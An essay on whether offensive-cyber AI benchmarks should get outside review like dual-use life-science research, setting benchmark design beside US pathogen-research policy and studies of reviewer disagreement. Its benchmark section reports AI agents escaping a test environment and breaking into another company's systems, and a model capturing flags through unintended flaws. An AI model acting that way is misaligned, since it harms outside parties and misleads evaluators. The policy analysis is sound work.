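# Should offensive-cyber AI benchmarks be reviewed like dual-use life-science research?

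## What dual-use research review and offensive-cyber benchmarks are

In dual-use research review, someone other than the researcher examines a legitimate scientific project for how it might help a person who wants to do harm. The reviewers can ask for changes, hold back details or stop the work. The practice developed in the life sciences around experiments on dangerous pathogens. An offensive-cyber benchmark is a set of tasks with an automatic grader that measures how well an AI model finds or exploits weaknesses in software and networks. University groups, companies and government institutes build these benchmarks, and many put the tasks online for anyone to download.

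Dual-use research review and offensive-cyber benchmarks have little shared history. They are worth comparing because a good test of skill at cyberattacks may also be a good tool for developing that skill. If so, the people who build and fund such tests might have a duty to explain the risk to someone outside their team before they publish, much as virologists do.

### Dual use, and research "of concern"

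The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) gives the usual definitions. Research is dual-use if scientists conduct it for peaceful and beneficial purposes but someone could deliberately misuse the results to endanger people, animals, plants or the environment. This includes much of ordinary biology. Dual-use research of concern (DURC) covers the much smaller set of work that someone could easily misapply "with no, or only minor, modification". A general method for growing cells is dual-use only in the broad sense, while instructions for making a flu virus spread more readily between mammals are of concern because someone could use them to cause harm with little further work.

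Deciding what falls in the smaller set takes judgement. The US National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) lists the questions involved, which are how much damage the information could do in the wrong hands, what materials and resources a person would need to cause harm with it, whether that person could get the information elsewhere, and what legitimate users would lose without it. The question about other sources concerns what AI policy calls marginal risk, or marginal uplift, which is the ability someone gains from a release beyond what they would have had anyway. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for AI developers, covers only this additional risk.

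At American research institutions, the researcher and a committee called an institutional review entity (IRE) make the first judgement. Under the US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a single federal board will also review the proposals that come closest to a newly prohibited category. Those rules apply to the life sciences, so a computer security group at the same institution can publish without review by either body. WHO also uses its terms for the life sciences, but adds that the principles hold for other scientific fields.

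Biosafety is the set of practices and containment measures that prevent accidents, such as a pathogen infecting a technician or leaking out of the building. Biosecurity concerns misuse, and covers the controls that keep people from stealing, diverting or deliberately releasing dangerous material, or from getting the information that goes with it. A laboratory can be excellent at one and careless about the other. WHO treats the oversight of dual-use research as a third pillar beside biosafety and laboratory biosecurity, but like biosecurity, it deals with what other people might do with the work. Cyber benchmarks raise both concerns, since an AI agent could accidentally be let out of its test environment, or a criminal could misuse the test by downloading it to train a better agent.

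### The parts of a benchmark

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is an offensive-cyber benchmark of 898 tasks built from real flaws in ordinary programs, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and the Linux kernel. For each task, the AI agent receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of one known flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent must turn that input into an attack that runs unauthorized code.

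The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer. It attacks a target inside the sandbox and can reset the target to a clean state whenever it breaks something. In *ExploitGym*, each target holds a flag, a freshly generated secret string stored where no legitimate request can reach it, and an agent shows that it got in by submitting the right string. A second AI system then reads the record of the attempt to check that the agent used the intended flaw. This check proved necessary, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the intended flaw for only 120 of them.

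Benchmark builders put a lot of effort into graders because fooling the grader may be easier for a model than doing the task. *ExploitBench* (2026), another benchmark built on the same JavaScript engine, tests an attack over three rounds and gives credit only if every round succeeds. Its grader collects the results through a private channel because a model could learn to cheat a grader that only looked for the right value on the screen.

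Many benchmarks also include reference solutions, which prove that a task is solvable and give the grader something to compare against. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) supplies a triggering input and a repair for each of 920 known flaws in 139 open-source projects. In the harder version of the test, the agent sees neither and must find a flaw, write an input that crashes the program, and repair the code. The grader checks that the crash occurs, that the repair removes it, and that the project's own tests still pass. It also checks whether the agent found the same flaw as the reference solution or a different one. *ExploitGym* does not have a reference exploit for every task because exploits are so hard to write. Wang and colleagues see a benefit in this, because models are less likely to have memorised the answers.

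The danger of a reference solution depends on its type. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels, using a 2016 flaw in the web programming language PHP as an example. A security analysis explains the faulty error handling. A proof of concept is an input that makes PHP crash, which only demonstrates the bug. An exploit uses the flaw to gain something unauthorised, in this case control of someone else's server. Public repositories often mix up the last two terms, and the boundary is blurry because some proofs of concept already include most of what an attacker needs. Saebo and colleagues therefore had three security experts grade proofs of concept on a four-step scale, from an input that only shows the bug is reachable to one that fully achieves the unauthorised goal. Pairs of experts chose the same step 52.5% of the time and agreed on whether a proof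 of concept was safe or risky 82.4% of the time.

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it needs agent software, often called a harness or scaffold, which passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output and keeps the attempt going. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) separates its open-source harness from its 15 challenges, of which the builders published 11 and held back 4. The choice of harness can affect the score considerably. When Shi and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two harnesses, it completed 10.6% of tasks in one and 5.4% in the other.

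The last part is the leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by score. A higher place on most AI leaderboards is good news for the developer, but Wang and colleagues warn that a higher score on their test means stronger exploitation ability, or more risk, not a better or safer model.

The tasks come in three main forms. Capture-the-flag challenges are puzzles, many of them from human hacking contests, in which the solver breaks into a small purpose-built system to retrieve a secret string. Real-vulnerability tasks, such as those in *ExploitGym* and *CyberGym-E2E*, use flaws that people have already found and reported in widely used software. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which the agent has to link many steps into one intrusion. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two ranges, one with a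 32-step attack on a corporate network and the other with a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Some tests of cyber knowledge use multiple-choice questions instead. These have no sandbox and nothing to attack, so they raise fewer of the concerns discussed below.

### Three routes from measuring a skill to raising it

A benchmark is capability-raising if its existence or release makes models better at the skill it measures. This could happen in three ways, which involve different parts of the benchmark.

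Somebody could use an executable benchmark to train a model to hack. Developers now improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Doing this for hacking requires tasks, a safe place to run the attempts and a scorer that is hard to fool, and an executable benchmark provides all three. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno observes that AI training favours skills that are easy to check, and gives this as a reason why cyber ability has advanced faster than other dangerous abilities. When builders make a grader harder to cheat, they therefore make the benchmark more reliable for training as well as for measurement. Withholding the reference solutions does little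 to prevent its use in training, because a grader that only checks for a flag or a crash works without them.

A benchmark can also become a target, even if nobody trains on its tasks. A public score lets developers compare their systems and gives them a reason to improve their results by choosing different training data, rewriting instructions or improving the harness. Benchmark papers can directly help them do this. Shi and colleagues examined failed attempts, looking for "actionable directions for improving agent frameworks", and suggested specialised sub-agents, better search tools and tighter management of the model's working memory. Such advice is normal and useful in most of computer science, but here it is advice on making an agent better at finding exploitable flaws, and also at repairing them.

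The remaining route is the worked attack material that a benchmark may contain: triggering inputs, exploit scripts and step-by-step records. A person could use these directly, without any AI, or give them to a model as examples. How much this adds depends on what was already available. Shi and colleagues included only flaws that were already public and repaired. Wang and colleagues drew partly on flaw reports that had no triggering input, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write the missing ones. These inputs are new even where the flaw is old. But for some Linux tasks, they took the precaution of reducing complete public exploits to inputs that only trigger the flaw.

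Running an offensive-cyber benchmark can be dangerous even if it is never published. The evaluator gives a capable agent the goal of breaking into something, often with the usual safeguards switched off, because a test shows little about what a model can do if the model refuses. Wang and colleagues switched them off with the model developers' agreement. Safety then depends on the sandbox. Saebo and colleagues let their agents reach targets only over an isolated network with no internet connection. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment during a cyber evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. This risk is the counterpart of biosafety risk in life-science research, and a review that looked only at publication would miss it.

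### The case for asking and the case against

The argument for some form of outside review starts with the fact that benchmark builders publish largely on their own judgement. In a short statement at the end of their paper, Shi and colleagues grant that the capabilities involved "could potentially lower the barrier to offensive cyber activity if misapplied", but answer that the flaws are old, that the benchmark also measures repair, and that open evaluation helps the research community to develop safeguards. These reasons are sensible and may well be right, but Shi and colleagues were judging a release that their own work depended on. Wang and colleagues, whose tasks require complete exploits, leave the ethical tensions to "multi-stakeholder discussions that go beyond the scope of our work". Part of the difficulty in the life sciences is that many researchers may not fully recognise when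 their work has dual-use potential, as WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) notes. Security researchers can hardly fail to notice, but they mostly lack a disinterested person to check their reasoning and a settled standard to check it against. Even for the narrower task of running benchmarks soundly, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge", and proposes to make them voluntary.

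The argument against review is that nobody knows how dangerous a model is without measuring it. The amount of data and computing power used to build a model gives only a rough idea of what it can do, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute points out, so somebody has to test it. Companies and governments use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs and who may have access to it. If a review committee delays or discourages tests built by outsiders, a disproportionate share of the remaining measurements will come from the companies that sell the models. Delay is a particular problem in this field because models are improving quickly. According to CSIS, AISI reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete by themselves was doubling every few months. A slow review could therefore approve a test that is already too easy for current models. Defenders would also lose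 out, since they judge which repairs are urgent by whether a flaw can be exploited. A determined attacker, meanwhile, may not need the benchmark. Much of the raw material comes from public bug reports, including those from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that had found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software by May 2025. A well-resourced group could turn these reports into a private training environment that no reviewer would see.

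## What the life-science rules require, step by step

The American rules began as a list of worrying experiments. *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a report from the National Academies' National Research Council, listed seven kinds that someone other than the researcher should review before work starts. These were experiments that would show how to defeat a vaccine, make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs, make it more virulent, help it spread, change which species it infects, help it escape diagnosis or detection, or turn an agent or toxin into a weapon. The report defined each kind by its result rather than by the organism, so work on an obscure microbe could qualify as easily as work on smallpox. The list was only advice, and the federal government did not issue a policy on dual-use research of concern until 2012.

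### Fifteen agents and seven effects

Under the 2012 policy, federal agencies had to search their own grant portfolios for research of concern. A second policy, from September 2014, required research institutions to do the same for work on their own premises. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research, explained both policies in a companion guide, *Tools for the Identification, Assessment, Management, and Responsible Communication* (2014).

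The government had by then narrowed the 2004 idea considerably. A project came under the policies only if it used one of 15 listed agents, among them the Ebola and smallpox viruses, the anthrax bacterium and highly pathogenic bird flu. It also had to produce, aim to produce or be likely to produce one of seven effects:

1. making the agent's consequences more harmful
2. disrupting immunity or a vaccine without a clinical or agricultural justification
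3. making the agent resist drugs or other treatments, or helping it evade detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making a host population more susceptible to it
7. creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent

Most of these items come from the 2004 list. The new version drops weaponisation, except for what remains in item 4, and adds items 6 and 7. NIH said the list of agents was kept short because many institutions had never run such a review, and the government wanted them to gain experience with the most dangerous agents before it considered adding more.

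Suppose a university team with federal funding wants to learn how highly pathogenic bird flu could become resistant to an antiviral drug, so that doctors would recognise resistance early. Because the virus is on the list, the principal investigator (the scientist who leads the project) must immediately refer the work to the IRE, the university's review committee, with an assessment of whether any of the seven effects applies. This is required even if the investigator expects none of them. Basing referral on a list is sensible because anyone can check whether a laboratory works with a listed virus, whereas predicting misuse takes judgement that the investigator may lack or have reasons not to exercise. The duty continues throughout the project, so the investigator may have to return the work to the committee after a surprising result or when a paper is drafted.

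The IRE has at least five members. A university can create a new committee, use the biosafety committee it already has, or rely on an outside one, including a commercial provider. Members who work on a project or have a direct financial interest in it must recuse themselves from its review. The committee needs enough scientific breadth to judge the institution's research and some understanding of risk assessment, but NIH did not expect its members to be experts in national security.

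The committee first confirms that the team will use the listed virus rather than an officially excluded weakened strain. It then checks the investigator's assessment of the seven effects. A project that uses an excluded strain or involves none of the seven effects needs no further review. The bird-flu project involves drug resistance, the third effect on the list, so its review continues.

The two lists do not settle whether the project is of concern, so the committee must decide that next. It asks largely the same questions as the National Academies, but also considers how soon someone could misuse the results and whether existing countermeasures would limit the damage. The project adds little for an attacker if other laboratories have already published the changes that make the virus resistant, but a new route to resistance against a widely used drug would be much more worrying. The committee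 has to judge this marginal uplift before anyone has done the experiment.

If the committee finds that the research is of concern, it turns to the benefits. NIH gave committees more detailed questions about risks than about benefits, because the scientists on them are likely to have more practice assessing benefits. It also cautioned against taking "weighing" literally, because risks and benefits can rarely be measured in the same units. Members were to express their judgements in phrases such as "highly likely" or "with great difficulty" and use discussion to expose one another's biases. This approach leaves room for two competent committees to reach opposite conclusions from the same facts, and nothing in the procedure would reveal the disagreement.

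The last step was a risk mitigation plan. The committee could require better containment, extra training or more frequent checks, and could name in advance the results that would require the team to stop and return to the committee. It could also ask whether a strain that existing drugs still control would answer the scientific question. For publication, the options included changing the time or venue, removing specific details, and having the institution or funding agency review the manuscript. NIH stressed that the decision about communicating results was not a simple yes or no.

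The institution had 30 days after the review to report the outcome to the funding agency. It had 90 days from a finding of concern to submit a draft plan, and the agency was supposed to finalise it within another 60, so the plan could take about five months. Once the plan was in force, the IRE had to review it at least once a year.

The 2014 procedure focused on managing the risks of research rather than refusing it. NIH expected institutions to carry out and publish the vast majority of research of concern, and it encouraged committees to consult the funding agency if they saw no alternative to stopping a project.

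### The 2017 and 2024 policies, and the order that displaced them

Guidance from 2017 added a stricter review for projects likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or virulent. A panel at the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, would review these projects before the government funded them. The bird-flu team would have faced this panel if it had set out to make the virus spread more easily, but probably not for drug resistance alone. The panel relied on the funding agencies to refer projects to it. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, points out that the 2024 policy still let agencies such as NIH decide which experiments qualified for the stricter review.

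That 2024 policy came from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). It merged the documents of 2012, 2014 and 2017 into one, with separate categories for dual-use research of concern and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. COGR, an association of research universities, said the policy "vastly expands" the agents and experiments needing review, and complained about the burden. The U.S. government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) set 6 May 2025 as the effective date, which gave institutions a year to prepare.

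On 5 May 2025, one day before that date, the White House issued Executive Order 14292, which gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order defined dangerous gain-of-function research as work that could cause disease by making an infectious agent or toxin more pathogenic or more transmissible (NIH, 2025). Under its *Implementation Update* (2025), issued two days later, NIH stopped accepting applications for such research and dropped its plans for applying the 2024 policy. Institutions had until 30 June to look for projects that NIH had missed.

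For over a year, the order left American laboratories with a suspension to obey but no settled procedure for getting a project approved. In July 2025 the Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises Congress, found it unclear whether the older rules still applied to research that the 2024 policy would have covered. OSTP's 120 days ran out in early September 2025, but the replacement is dated 20 July 2026.

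### A risk test in place of a list

The US government's July 2026 policy applies to any microorganism, infectious material or biologically derived toxin that can harm living things, spoil food, water or equipment, or damage natural resources. It has no list of agents. Its seven outcomes repeat the seven effects of 2014 almost word for word, with two changes. Item 2 no longer has an exception for work with a clinical or agricultural justification, and item 1 now explicitly includes creating mirror organisms, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules.

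To count as worrying, research must now meet a further condition, that it "could result in significant negative societal consequences". These consequences are substantial harms to areas such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment, and they can come from information as well as from an escaped microbe. The policy replaces several standards with one. The US government presents the new standard as clear and the old ones as complex and subjective, but it is hard to see how the new one is less subjective. The bird-flu team could once look its virus up in a list, but a team working on a little-known plant fungus must now estimate for itself whether a change in the fungus could seriously damage farming. The advantage is that a dangerous project no longer escapes review just because nobody listed the organism.

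The policy sorts the research into two categories. Dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research is meant to produce one of the seven outcomes, produces it, or has a substantial risk of producing it, and could have the serious consequences described above. Federal agencies may not fund it. Potential DGOF research "could potentially" lead to such an outcome, meaning that experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. Agencies may fund potential DGOF research after a federal board has reviewed it.

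If the bird-flu team plans to produce a resistant virus, and that virus could do serious damage, the project looks like DGOF research, which cannot receive federal money. If the team is studying how the drug works and resistance might plausibly arise along the way, the project is potential DGOF research. A survey of resistance in samples that farms have already collected would probably be neither. The team could also appeal to a footnote in the policy, which says that the possible contribution to medical countermeasures should be weighed against the negative consequences. That footnote is hard to reconcile with the policy's opening declaration that some research should not happen "in any circumstance", because it seems to let benefits help decide whether an experiment is prohibited.

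Separate rules cover work abroad. Agencies may not fund life-science research in countries of concern, or by institutions or individuals of concern outside the United States. For other countries, they must judge whether local oversight is good enough.

### From attestation to audit

The procedure starts before the team applies for a grant. The principal investigator decides whether the project is DGOF research, potential DGOF research, or neither, and signs a written attestation of that judgement. A designated official at the institution certifies that the application is truthful, and the institution attests that the investigator classified the project correctly. If the investigator thinks the project may fall in either DGOF category, the investigator and the IRE complete an initial risk-benefit analysis before the team submits the application.

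The funding agency checks the attestations in proposals it is considering and looks for cases that the investigator and institution missed. If it wants to fund a potential DGOF project, it asks for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan, which the IRE and the investigator again prepare together. These go to the independent third-party review body (ITPRB), which should advise the agency within 90 calendar days "to the extent practicable". In a declared public health or agricultural emergency, or if the research is critical to national security, senior officials can request a 30-day review. The agency decides whether to fund the project after receiving the ITPRB's recommendation.

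The IRE still needs at least five members. All must have relevant life-science expertise and no conflict of interest in the research they review, and the policy encourages institutions to add people from the local community and the biosafety committee. The IRE now writes the central documents jointly with the investigator whose project is under review. The 2014 rules also involved the investigator, in an "ongoing dialogue", but left the assessment to the IRE. Under the new rules, an independent view of the project therefore depends more on the federal board.

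The ITPRB should be fairly independent of the projects it reviews, but not of the government. The agencies that fund the research are supposed to set it up, and its members will include government officials and experts in fields from microbiology to ethics and law enforcement. The members must be named and have no conflicts of interest, and the board must publish a yearly report on its recommendations. The board is based on a policy that OSTP will revisit at least every four years, so a later administration could remove it without a vote in Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill that a committee reported in September 2025, would establish a Life Sciences Research Security Board by law. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists independent federal review as one option and a ban on federal funding as another.

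The 2014 risk plan allowed research of concern to proceed with precautions, but the 2026 plan must set out changes to the experiment that will keep it from becoming DGOF research. The formal definition adds that it is not a plan for allowing "DGOF or potential DGOF research". This is puzzling, because an agency may fund potential DGOF research after the board's review. Agencies will have to resolve this in their guidance.

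Once the work begins, the IRE checks at least once a year that the team is following the plan. If the risk rises, the investigator should stop the work and tell the IRE, the institution's designated official and the funding agency. If the research may have become DGOF research, the investigator must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

Most projects will never get this far, because their investigators will attest that the work is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF research. The ITPRB may audit a random selection of these negative attestations, up to 25% of them a year. An investigator who wrongly answers "no" therefore has at least a 75% chance of avoiding the random audit that year, although the funding agency may catch the mistake in its own check. An investigator who answers "maybe" must prepare an analysis and a plan, and wait about three months.

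Heavy penalties are meant to offset this incentive. A deliberately false attestation can lead to the loss of federal research funding and up to five years' ineligibility for federal life-science money. Failing to recognise and report unanticipated DGOF research can have the same result. Agencies may treat one researcher's violation as a violation by the institution. Grant terms will also make compliance material to payment under the False Claims Act, which the government uses against people who obtain its money dishonestly. Still, it is harder to prove that someone lied about a judgement of risk than that they hid a listed virus. Attestation now depends largely on an opinion, rather than on a fact that others could check, as referral did in 2014, so the quality of the audits will matter more.

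The policy gives little guidance on publication. Journals "should consider" setting up procedures for potential DGOF papers, and authors should describe their precautions if a journal asks. A risk plan can include information controls, and institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. But unlike the 2014 guide, the policy does not cover in detail how to communicate results. The older guide is the more useful model for an offensive-cyber benchmark because releasing the benchmark creates the main opportunity for misuse.

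### Whether the new system is running

Federal agencies had until 18 October 2026 to establish the ITPRB and until 17 November to give institutions guidance, counting from 20 July. As of early December 2026, both dates have passed, but it is uncertain whether the agencies met either. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, projects already flagged as potential DGOF research were to stay paused until both the board and the guidance were in place. The procedure above may therefore not be in operation yet, and a laboratory with a paused project would need NIH's latest instructions to know whether it can use it.

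Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their IREs, name the responsible official and adopt internal procedures. They cannot send a potential DGOF proposal to a funding agency before those procedures exist. If a university finished these steps on the deadline and submitted a proposal immediately, the board's advice might not arrive until mid-April 2027, even if the agency caused no delay.

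The text is also inconsistent about which institutions need an IRE. One passage requires one only at institutions that propose or support federally funded research with DGOF potential, while the implementation section requires one at every institution that receives any federal life-science money. FASEB's *Washington Update*, from a federation of biological research societies, adopts the wider reading. Under that reading, a small college with a single harmless biology grant would have to find five qualified people for a committee that may never have a case to review.

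NIH is rewriting its biosafety rules. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending guidelines written for genetically engineered material to all biohazards and strengthening the biosafety committees. The comment period ended on 19 October. The proposal is separate from the guidance the July policy requires.

### Federal money and the computational exemption

The July policy works mainly through federal life-science funding. An institution that accepts this money must evaluate all its life-science research, including projects that a company or charity pays for, and report any privately funded DGOF or potential DGOF research every year. The funding ban does not cover the privately funded project itself. The US government only "strongly encouraged" institutions to have plans for stopping such work. It gave the same encouragement to institutions with no federal funding and warned them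 that ignoring it could affect their eligibility later. According to a footnote, stopping all DGOF research in the United States would need further legislation. The 2014 policy similarly required an institution with any federal life-science funding to review all its work on the 15 agents, whoever paid for it.

A rule of this kind for offensive-cyber benchmarks could bind a university group that depends on federal computer-science grants. A company that pays for its own benchmark would have little to lose by ignoring it, and a foreign government's institute would have even less. The current policy covers only the life sciences, so it applies to none of them.

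Even within biology, the policy places few limits on software. Purely computational (in silico) research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". Such research includes building models and software, and even using them to design new forms of biological agents. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify an actual agent in a way that meets either definition. A team could therefore use a computer to predict which changes would make bird flu resistant to a drug, and the prohibition would not apply until the team planned to make the virus. Because the policy counts bioinformatics as life-science research, computational biologists who want federal money would still have to evaluate their project and sign an attestation, though they could truthfully answer "no".

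The exemption for in silico work is older than the risk test. In 2014 NIH also excluded such experiments from review, along with work that used only the genes of a listed agent. This makes some sense in biology, because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone until somebody makes the organism, and the rules can still apply at that step. An exploit has no such later step because it is already software, as are the sandbox and grader that come with it. Copying the July policy into computing without changing this clause would exempt every offensive-cyber benchmark unless an entity of concern was involved.

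For now, the government's approach to AI in biology is to monitor it. OSTP will convene an interagency group to follow developments where AI meets the biological sciences, including computational research, but the policy gives the group no power to review or stop a project. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the guidance alludes to AI's risks but does not ban its use in hazardous biological projects. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a survey of policies and options for Congress, has separate sections on privately funded research and on the convergence of AI with the life sciences.

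## Surveys, interviews and a rating experiment on the reviewers

Under the 2014 procedure, a project normally goes to only one committee, so no one would notice if another committee would have reached the opposite conclusion. To find out how often this might happen, researchers have to give the same projects to many reviewers. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) did this with four real projects. They knew of very little earlier research of this kind.

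### Four projects and 67 reviewers

The projects came from iGEM, an international competition in which teams, mostly of undergraduates, spend a summer engineering organisms. One team wanted insects to carry protective viruses to crops, a method that someone might adapt to spread harmful viruses. Another worked on building proteins from unusual amino acids, which might help someone design new toxins or get past the checks on synthetic DNA orders. A third altered a cockroach-killing fungus so that it could evade the insects' immune systems. The fourth engineered *E. coli* bacteria to make psilocybin, a psychedelic drug that researchers are studying as a treatment for mental illness.

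Between July and November 2021, 18 experienced reviewers and 49 recent iGEM participants assessed these projects. For each project, they read a packet of four to eight pages and answered questions adapted from NIH's 2014 guide. They then rated the overall risk of misuse from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) and considered eight possible precautions. Nobody had to assess all four projects, and the experienced reviewers assessed two on average, so each project received only 8 to 11 assessments from them.

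For two of the projects, the experts' risk ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Greene and colleagues had expected the experts to vary less than the students, because experts share more knowledge and experience, but found no sign of this. With so few experts, they could easily have missed a modest difference. They also gave everyone the government's definition and asked what percentage of current synthetic biology research could be of concern. The experts' answers ranged from 3% to 100%, with an average of 46%. Four of the 17 who answered put the figure at 10% or less. With answers this far apart, the experts were probably not all applying the definition in the same way.

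The cockroach fungus project got the lowest risk ratings, averaging 1.6 among the experts, all of whom were content for it to continue. Yet iGEM considers it a near miss because the team had not addressed dual use, and in 2019 iGEM added new rules on gain-of-function projects. The reviewers did not know this when they assessed the project. iGEM may be wrong, since nobody has an objective measure of the risk, but the example is a reason not to treat agreement among reviewers as proof that they are right.

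The table below ranks the eight precautions by their popularity among the experts. The percentages combine experts and students over 100 assessments. Greene and colleagues report totals only for the two most popular and two least popular precautions, so the table gives a range for the other four.

| Precaution | What it might involve | Rank among experts | Endorsed by all reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
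| Manage communications | Agreeing a plan for publication, perhaps with details removed | 1 | 58% |
| Improve biosecurity | Controlling access to the laboratory, materials or data | 2 | 22% to 58% |
| Improve biosafety | Using better containment or protective equipment | 3 | 22% to 58% |
| Study countermeasures | Checking that existing defences work against the product | 4 | 60% |
| More monitoring | Reporting more often, or at set milestones | 5 | 22% to 58% |
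| More training | Taking a course or seeking expert advice | 6 | 22% to 58% |
| Modify the project | Using a weakened strain or a different method | 7 | 22% |
| Stop the project | Ending the work | 8 | 11% |

The anonymised responses are public, as *Greene et al. 2025 data* (2025), so anyone could work out the experts' own rate for each precaution.

Two randomly chosen experts who had assessed the same project agreed on about 60% of the precautions, only slightly more than would be expected by chance. The experts endorsed an average of 2.43 of the eight precautions, or about 30%, and two people who each ticked 30% of the boxes at random would agree 58% of the time, mostly on which boxes to leave empty. Agreement was 81% on whether to modify or stop a project, because few experts wanted to do either, and 53% on the other six precautions.

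Two of eight experts endorsed stopping the insect project, and one of eight endorsed stopping the psilocybin project. These counts may overstate support for stopping, because Greene and colleagues counted "seriously consider" as an endorsement, along with the stronger answer that the team should not continue without the precaution.

Answering the government's questions did not seem to change the students' minds. They rated each project's risk immediately after reading about it and again after answering the questions, and the average ratings hardly changed. The experts gave only one rating, so it is unclear whether the questions affected them more. Reviewers who were excited about a project did not rate it as any less risky. This is mildly reassuring, although none of them was judging their own work.

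Several features of the experiment may have exaggerated the disagreement. The reviewers worked alone rather than in panels and, unlike real committees, could not ask the teams for more information. Greene and colleagues looked for projects that had raised concern in the past, while iGEM's rules exclude much clearly high-risk work, so the four projects were probably neither obviously safe nor obviously dangerous. None of them involved a listed agent, so neither the 2014 nor the 2024 policy would have required a committee to review them. This matters less now that the July 2026 policy has dropped the list, because investigators must make the same kind of open-ended judgement about any organism that could do harm. A committee reviewing cyber benchmarks would also have no list to rely on.

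Security experts may find some of their judgements easier. Pairs of experts in the *CyberDualEval* study usually agreed on whether a proof of concept was safe or risky, but they only had to decide what the code does, not who might misuse it or how much damage would follow.

### How often two panels would disagree

Because committees have at least five members, some individual differences should cancel out. Suppose 70% of all qualified reviewers would demand a certain change to a project. A university chooses five of them at random, and the panel demands the change if at least three members want it. The probability of this is the sum of the probabilities that exactly three, four or five members do:

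10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If another university with the same project chooses its own five reviewers, the probability that one panel demands the change and the other does not is 2 × 0.84 × 0.16, or about 27%. It rises to 50% if reviewers are evenly divided.

| Reviewers who want the change | Panels that demand it | Two panels disagree | Two individuals disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
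| 25% | 10% | 19% | 38% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 58% | 65% | 46% | 49% |
| 70% | 84% | 27% | 42% |
| 80% | 94% | 11% | 32% |

The 58% row uses the endorsement rate for a communications plan, the precaution closest to what a committee might ask of a benchmark builder before a release. At that rate, replacing one reviewer with a panel of five reduces disagreement only from 49% to 46%. A panel would need about a hundred members to reduce it to 10%.

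That 58% is an average over four projects and includes students, so it may overstate how much reviewers disagree about any one project. Reviewers recommended better biosecurity for the psilocybin project more than 80% of the time, presumably because someone might steal the drug. At 80%, two panels would disagree only about 11% of the time. Greene and colleagues suggest making default rules where reviewers nearly agree, as they do here, which would leave committees more time for the difficult questions.

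The calculation assumes that panel members vote without talking to each other. Discussion could bring different panels closer together if it gave them the same facts. One member might know how often projects of this type succeed, or what a malicious group could realistically do with the results. For this reason, Greene and colleagues expect real panels to vary less than individuals.

But a panel can discuss only the views and knowledge its members bring, and a group that already agrees tends to become more certain as it talks. If a quarter of experts would stop the insect project, a five-person panel has a 24% chance of including none of them. For the psilocybin project, which one expert in eight would stop, the chance is 51%.

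Discussion could even make panels at different institutions disagree more often. Suppose the case for stopping the insect project is so persuasive that one member who supports stopping it always convinces the other four. About 76% of panels would then stop the project and 24% would let it continue, so two panels would disagree 36% of the time, compared with 19% under a simple majority vote. Every panel would be unanimous, and the process would seem to its members to be working well.

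Some disagreements have little to do with facts. The experts rated the psilocybin project's risk at 1.8 on average and the students at 3.5, possibly because they disagreed about whether making an illegal drug counts as dual use. A clearer definition would settle that, but it would not help two reviewers who expect the same harm and differ on how much risk the public should bear. Greene and colleagues propose setting a common threshold, as American regulators do for nuclear accidents, but admit that the risks of misuse are much harder to model. They also point out that reviewers have less need to agree about a risk if the precaution imposes little burden.

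### Who does the work

An institution needs staff who know enough to spot a risky project and have time to look for one. For *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (2024), Gillum, Tran and colleagues sent a survey in March and April 2024 to 1,096 people, all members of the professional association ABSA International or contacts for institutional biosafety committees. They received 541 full or partial responses and set aside 21 from outside the United States.

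Most respondents specialized in preventing accidents. Of the 295 who said how they divided their time, 205 (69%) spent about three-quarters or more of it on biosafety, and 73 (25%) split it evenly between biosafety and biosecurity. Only 17 spent most of it on biosecurity (just under 6%, although the article's text gives about 7%). Many of the others had some biosecurity duties, but someone excellent at containment and waste disposal may not be the best judge of how a terrorist group could use a published method.

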